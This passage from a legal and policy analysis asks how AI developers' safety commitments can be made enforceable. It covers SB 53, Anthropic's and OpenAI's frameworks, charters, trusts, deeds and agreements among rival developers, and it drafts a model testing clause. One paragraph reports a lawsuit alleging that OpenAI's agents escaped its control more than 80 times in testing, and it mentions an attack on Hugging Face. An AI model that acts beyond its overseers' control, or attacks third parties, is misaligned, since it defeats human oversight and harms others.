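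This division determines what California can enforce. If Anthropic breaks a promise in the compliance framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty. If it breaks a promise made only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, such as arranging the yearly outside review of its procedures, it has not obviously violated SB 53. OpenAI made a similar division when it left its duty to halt development out of its Frontier Governance Framework.

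In its post introducing the compliance framework, Anthropic praised SB 53 for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". Wu quotes it as adding that the law ensures companies' transparency commitments "can’t be abandoned quietly later". The law still lets companies drop commitments from their frameworks if they do so openly. Two months later, Anthropic openly withdrew its pause commitment from the voluntary policy. If that commitment had been in the compliance framework, SB 53 would have required Anthropic to publish the change and a justification, and Anthropic published both anyway.

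Keeping the documents separate helps readers tell which promises the company accepts as legally enforceable, and it lets Anthropic set ambitious goals in the voluntary policy without risking a fine whenever it misses one. But it also lets a company keep its most demanding commitments out of the document that the state enforces.

The law still applies to the voluntary policy in part. SB 53 bans false statements by a developer about how it manages catastrophic risk, whatever document they appear in. If Anthropic skipped the yearly review and then publicly claimed to have done it, California could sue over the false claim.

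The attorney general might go further and argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy is itself a framework under SB 53. The statute defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the policy well. Anthropic could answer that the law requires only one framework and that the company has said which document that is. If the attorney general won, the law would require Anthropic to comply with the policy, but other companies might respond by publishing less.

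## How to write a safety commitment that binds

A safety commitment binds a company best if it names a promisee who gives something in return, applies on a trigger that outsiders can observe, requires a definite action, and sets a standard that someone else can judge. It should also restrict amendment, last for a fixed term and provide a remedy. Most published frameworks contain sentences that do few of these things, such as this invented but typical one:

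> Where appropriate, we aim to work with outside experts to assess our most capable models for severe biological risks before deployment. We may update this policy as the science develops.

Suppose the hospital asks the developer to turn this sentence into a term of their contract.

### Redrafting the clause

The hospital would first make itself the promisee by adding, "In return for the hospital's annual fee, the developer promises the hospital that". This supplies consideration, and the developer can no longer say that it was addressing no one in particular. But the developer still promises only that it "aims" to do something.

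The words "where appropriate" and "our most capable models" let the developer decide when the clause applies. To remove that discretion, the hospital could replace them with wording that covers any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or that scores at least 50% on a named biology test. The clause needs both triggers because a dangerous model may fall below the computing threshold, and a test may not reveal everything a model can do.

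Next, "aim to work with outside experts to assess" becomes "will have Laboratory A test". The promise is no longer illusory, because the developer can no longer skip the test. But it could still release the model after a terrible result, because it has promised only to have the model tested.

The clause therefore needs a passing mark. The developer could promise not to release a model until the laboratory certifies that the model gave untrained volunteers little more help than a search engine did. The developer would then lose the right to overrule a bad result, which is probably the most valuable freedom the original sentence gave it. In return, it could fairly ask for a second laboratory if the first had not reported within 45 days. Someone else should choose the second laboratory, because the developer could pick a lenient one.

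Under the original wording, the developer could rewrite the policy whenever it liked. Requiring written consent from both sides removes that power, even when there are good scientific reasons for a change. The hospital could soften this by letting the developer make the clause stricter without the hospital's consent.

An end date prevents the developer from withdrawing the commitment early on reasonable notice, as Pacific Bell withdrew its employment policy. It also limits how long a badly chosen test binds the developer.

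Finally, the hospital needs a remedy that doesn't depend on proving a loss, since an untested model may cause it no harm. The contract could let the hospital leave and recover its fee. The parties could also agree on a larger sum, but American courts treat it as an unenforceable penalty if it is unreasonably large compared with the expected or actual loss. A court order to comply would help more, but only if the hospital learned of the problem in time, so the developer should have to send the hospital the certificate before release.

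The finished clause might read:

> In return for the hospital's annual fee, the developer promises the hospital not to release a covered model until Laboratory A, or a substitute chosen under Schedule 3, certifies that the model has passed the volunteer test. A model passes if untrained volunteers complete, on average, at most one more of the ten tasks in Schedule 1 with the model than with a search engine. A covered model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train or that scores at least 50% on the test in Schedule 2. The developer will send the hospital the certificate at least seven days before release. This clause applies to every model released before 1 January 2029. Neither party may weaken it without the other's written consent. If the developer breaks it, the hospital may end the contract, recover that year's fee and ask a court to order compliance.

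The clause protects the public only as long as the hospital insists on it. The hospital could agree to drop it for a discount, and few customers are important enough to a developer to get such a clause. A government buying for many departments would have a better chance. Other instruments can give people with different interests the right to enforce a commitment.

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

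In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. It had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and were reviewing the plan. Both obtained safety promises and agreed not to object.

The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on 27 October looks much more like a contract than any published framework does. OpenAI made promises about its structure and safety, and Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI's information was accurate and complete. He did not control that condition, so his promise was not illusory. In the memorandum he also "expressly reserves all rights and waives none", but a court would probably not let this general reservation cancel his clear promise. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes, and the memorandum ends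 only if both sides consent in writing.

Delaware's arrangement also addresses the problem of who the promisee is. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Members of the public still cannot sue, but a public official can act for them. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if a dispute arose.

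OpenAI's most important promise is that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The company's directors must also consider only OpenAI's mission, not financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. On paper, this duty is stricter than the balancing duty of Anthropic's directors.

These promises determine who may stop a release, but they set no conditions under which anyone must stop one. OpenAI would not break the memorandum even if the committee approved every model for ten years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a critic, Robert Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. That goes too far as a matter of law, because the committee's power is real even if unused, just as United's power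 to revoke its arbitration policy counted in *Cheek* even though the company had never used it. Weissman is right, however, that the committee's power protects no one if it is never used.

Whether the nonprofit uses its power depends partly on who sits on its board. OpenAI had promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and in September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The other nine directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site. The memorandum entitles the nonprofit to the company staff and resources it reasonably needs, but it doesn't require OpenAI to staff the safety committee properly, although the site says it does.

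Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, thinks the settlement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals. But in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), she says that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

OpenAI also has a way out. The nonprofit controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, and its board can decide to give them up. It would probably have to give Bonta 21 days' notice, because control of the company would change. He could go to court in that time, but the memorandum gives him no veto. A later attorney general could also agree to end the memorandum, and the public would have no say.

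The memorandum does little to regulate what happens before a release. In November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents, announcing the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He sued under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. The memorandum would have been a weak basis for the case, because its only general promise to reduce risk is that OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others".

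### Charters and trusts

A company can also put a safety commitment in its charter, which its directors must obey. But the charter of a public benefit corporation mainly permits directors to put other interests ahead of profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, illustrates this with the sale of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Elon Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest too.

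Anthropic's directors can hold back a profitable but dangerous model without wronging shareholders, though their duty to balance interests does not require it. Experts told ABC News that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

Shareholders can sue over that balance if they own 2% of a public benefit corporation. If its shares are listed, they need only $2 million worth when that is less than 2%. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so a small group of safety-minded investors could now own enough to sue. They would probably lose because of the latitude Delaware law gives directors. They would have a much better case if the charter barred the company from releasing a covered model without a laboratory's certificate. Few companies would accept such a detailed rule in a charter, partly because changing it generally takes both a board decision and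 a shareholder vote.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. But the company's prospectus denies them authority over daily management and strategy, as Popular AI reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The Responsible Scaling Policy gives them a few approval rights, which the board can amend. If the trustees thought a planned release was reckless, their main option would be to replace directors, which might take too long.

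Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also said he had seen no explicit rule that a decision to release a dangerous model must go to the board.

Anthropic's share offering made the trust easier to override. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a LessWrong post by loops, describes the earlier charter, under which shareholders could not convert the trust's special stock into ordinary shares without the trust's consent. The trust's own agreement was unpublished at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether it contained another way to dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz noted that the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together. The trust may therefore restrain outside investors better than it restrains the founders.

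### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues proposed a different kind of advance commitment, in which AI companies would agree to donate part of any profits that were enormous relative to the world economy. Suppose world output is $100 trillion, and a company promises to donate 20% of any yearly profit above 1% of that output. If its profit were $1.5 trillion, it would owe $100 billion. Accountants could check every number, though a company might try to move its profits to an affiliate that had not signed.

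Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and the proposal concludes that Delaware law would probably let directors commit so much of the shareholders' money. Delaware allows companies to make charitable gifts, and its courts usually defer to directors who have a plausible business reason. A company that signs early can immediately gain goodwill from employees and governments by promising a payment that will probably never fall due. The same reasoning favours signing safety commitments early, before a company knows which of its models they will delay.

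However, a promise that directors are free to make may still be unenforceable. A charity that only receives a pledge gives nothing in return, so the pledge lacks consideration. Several companies could fix this by exchanging pledges with one another, or the charity could promise to spend the money under agreed rules. Section 90 of the Restatement would make a charitable pledge binding even without consideration or proof of reliance, but many courts have not adopted that rule. The rule also would not cover a promise to test models, which is not a gift to charity.

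### English deeds

English law lets a company make a binding promise without receiving anything in return if it makes the promise in a deed. The document must make clear that it is a deed, and the company must sign and deliver it with certain formalities. In many American states a seal no longer has this effect. In *In re Greene*, for example, the court refused to enforce a man's sealed promise to pay his former lover.

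A developer could use a deed to promise outside testing to a named charity or to all its customers in England. The charity or customers would normally have 12 years to sue, twice as long as under an ordinary contract. But they would still have to prove a loss, and English courts do not usually order a company to keep a promise to someone who gave nothing in return.

The developer could avoid both problems by promising to pay the charity £10 million for each model it released without a certificate. English courts enforce an agreed sum if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to that interest. A court would probably not stop the release, but the developer would owe the charity the £10 million. The developer could not revoke the deed on its own unless it had reserved the power to.

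### Agreements that bind only when rivals join

Companies often say they cannot bind themselves because their rivals would gain. A developer could address this concern with a promise that takes effect only when four named rivals have signed the same one. Such a promise is not illusory, and each company's promise is consideration for the others'.

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain 10 if both are careful and 5 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gains 12 and the careful one gains 2. Each company does better by cutting corners, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful.

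Now suppose each company deposits 4 with an independent agent and forfeits it by rushing. If the other company is careful, rushing now yields 8 and being careful yields 10. If the other company rushes, rushing yields 1 and being careful yields 2. Each company therefore does better by being careful either way. The agreement would need an outside arbitrator to decide who had rushed, and the deposit would have to exceed what a company could gain by breaking its word, which could be billions of dollars for a leading AI developer.

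Competition law is a serious obstacle to such agreements. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay products might be one. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court held that they could not use the dangers of competition itself as a defence. In 1969 the Justice Department sued carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement.

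Developers would face less antitrust risk if they agreed on a test that each had to run but left each company to choose its own prices and release dates. They could also ask the Justice Department whether it intended to challenge their plan. A favourable answer would not stop customers or competitors from suing, so an agreement to pause together might need an exemption from Congress.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | How it can be undone |
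|---|---|---|
| Undertakings to attorneys general | The attorneys general | In California, both sides consent in writing; OpenAI's nonprofit can also give up its controlling shares |
| Customer contract | The customer | The term ends, or the customer agrees to a change |
| Public benefit charter | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The board and shareholders amend it |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, mainly by choosing directors | The founders and employees overrule it together |
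| English deed | The people it names | Its term ends, or those people release the company |
| Agreement among developers | The other signatories | The signatories agree to end it, or a court finds that it breaks competition law |

### Should companies bind themselves?

Companies have to choose safety thresholds before they know what future models will be able to do, so they may set one low enough to delay a harmless model or high enough to miss a dangerous one. Holden Karnofsky acknowledged this difficulty in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment that argued for "if-then commitments." Under such a commitment, if a model has a specified dangerous capability, the company must delay it until specified protections are in place.

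Karnofsky's main example concerns an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The commitment might apply once a model gave that person more than a 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Nobody could safely test this directly, so companies use easier tests, such as questions about biology, and apply the protections when the results suggest the capability is near. People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can accept the same commitment, because it requires little beyond testing until a model comes close.

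This structure reduces the harm from uncertainty, but the company may still have chosen the wrong test. An expiry date limits the damage, since a bad threshold in a two-year clause can delay products for at most two years. It also makes the company decide publicly whether to renew. In 2018 Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and Wildeford notes that it dropped this commitment in 2025. If the pledge had run for three years at a time, Google would have had to defend or abandon it in 2021 and again in 2024. A company could let a clause lapse just as a danger arrived, so the clause should continue to cover any model whose training began before the end date.

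Rivals may also refuse to follow the same commitments. Karnofsky suggests an escape clause that would release a company from its commitments if such a rival is close to building a more capable model. The concern is reasonable, but each company would judge its own rivals, which is also a weakness of Anthropic's competitor clause. A better clause would require an independent evaluator to confirm the rival's position and would replace the company's duty with a smaller one, such as waiting 30 days. The company would still be at some disadvantage, but it could calculate its maximum loss.

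The objection that companies will promise less is harder to answer. A lawyer who knows that the hospital can enforce every sentence will delete most of the ambitious ones, and outsiders will then know less about what the company hopes to do. Where state laws such as SB 53 enforce published frameworks, companies have already moved their most demanding language into separate documents. But a reader can learn from a short list of enforceable promises what the company would give up revenue to do, and she can't learn that from a long list of aims. A company can also publish its aims beside its promises if it clearly labels which are which.

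Like other defenders of voluntary pledges, Wildeford sees them as a first stage of regulation. He points out that airlines adopted safety practices before governments required them. He also warns against badly designed rules, citing American environmental reviews, which have delayed clean energy projects for years. But he doubts that AI leaves time for the usual cycle of failure and reform. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a collapse in 1911 killed 78 people, but an AI catastrophe might be too large to learn from.

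Companies can try out a future rule by committing firmly to it for two years. This is a better experiment than a flexible commitment, because a company that can change the rule whenever it is inconvenient never finds out what it would lose by following it. The choice of safeguards should stay flexible, but companies can more easily commit in advance to outside testing, publication of the results and short waits before release, because even if they choose these badly, they lose only some money and a few weeks.

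Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he thinks governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves. Binding contracts do not remove the need for regulation, because companies can decline to sign them.
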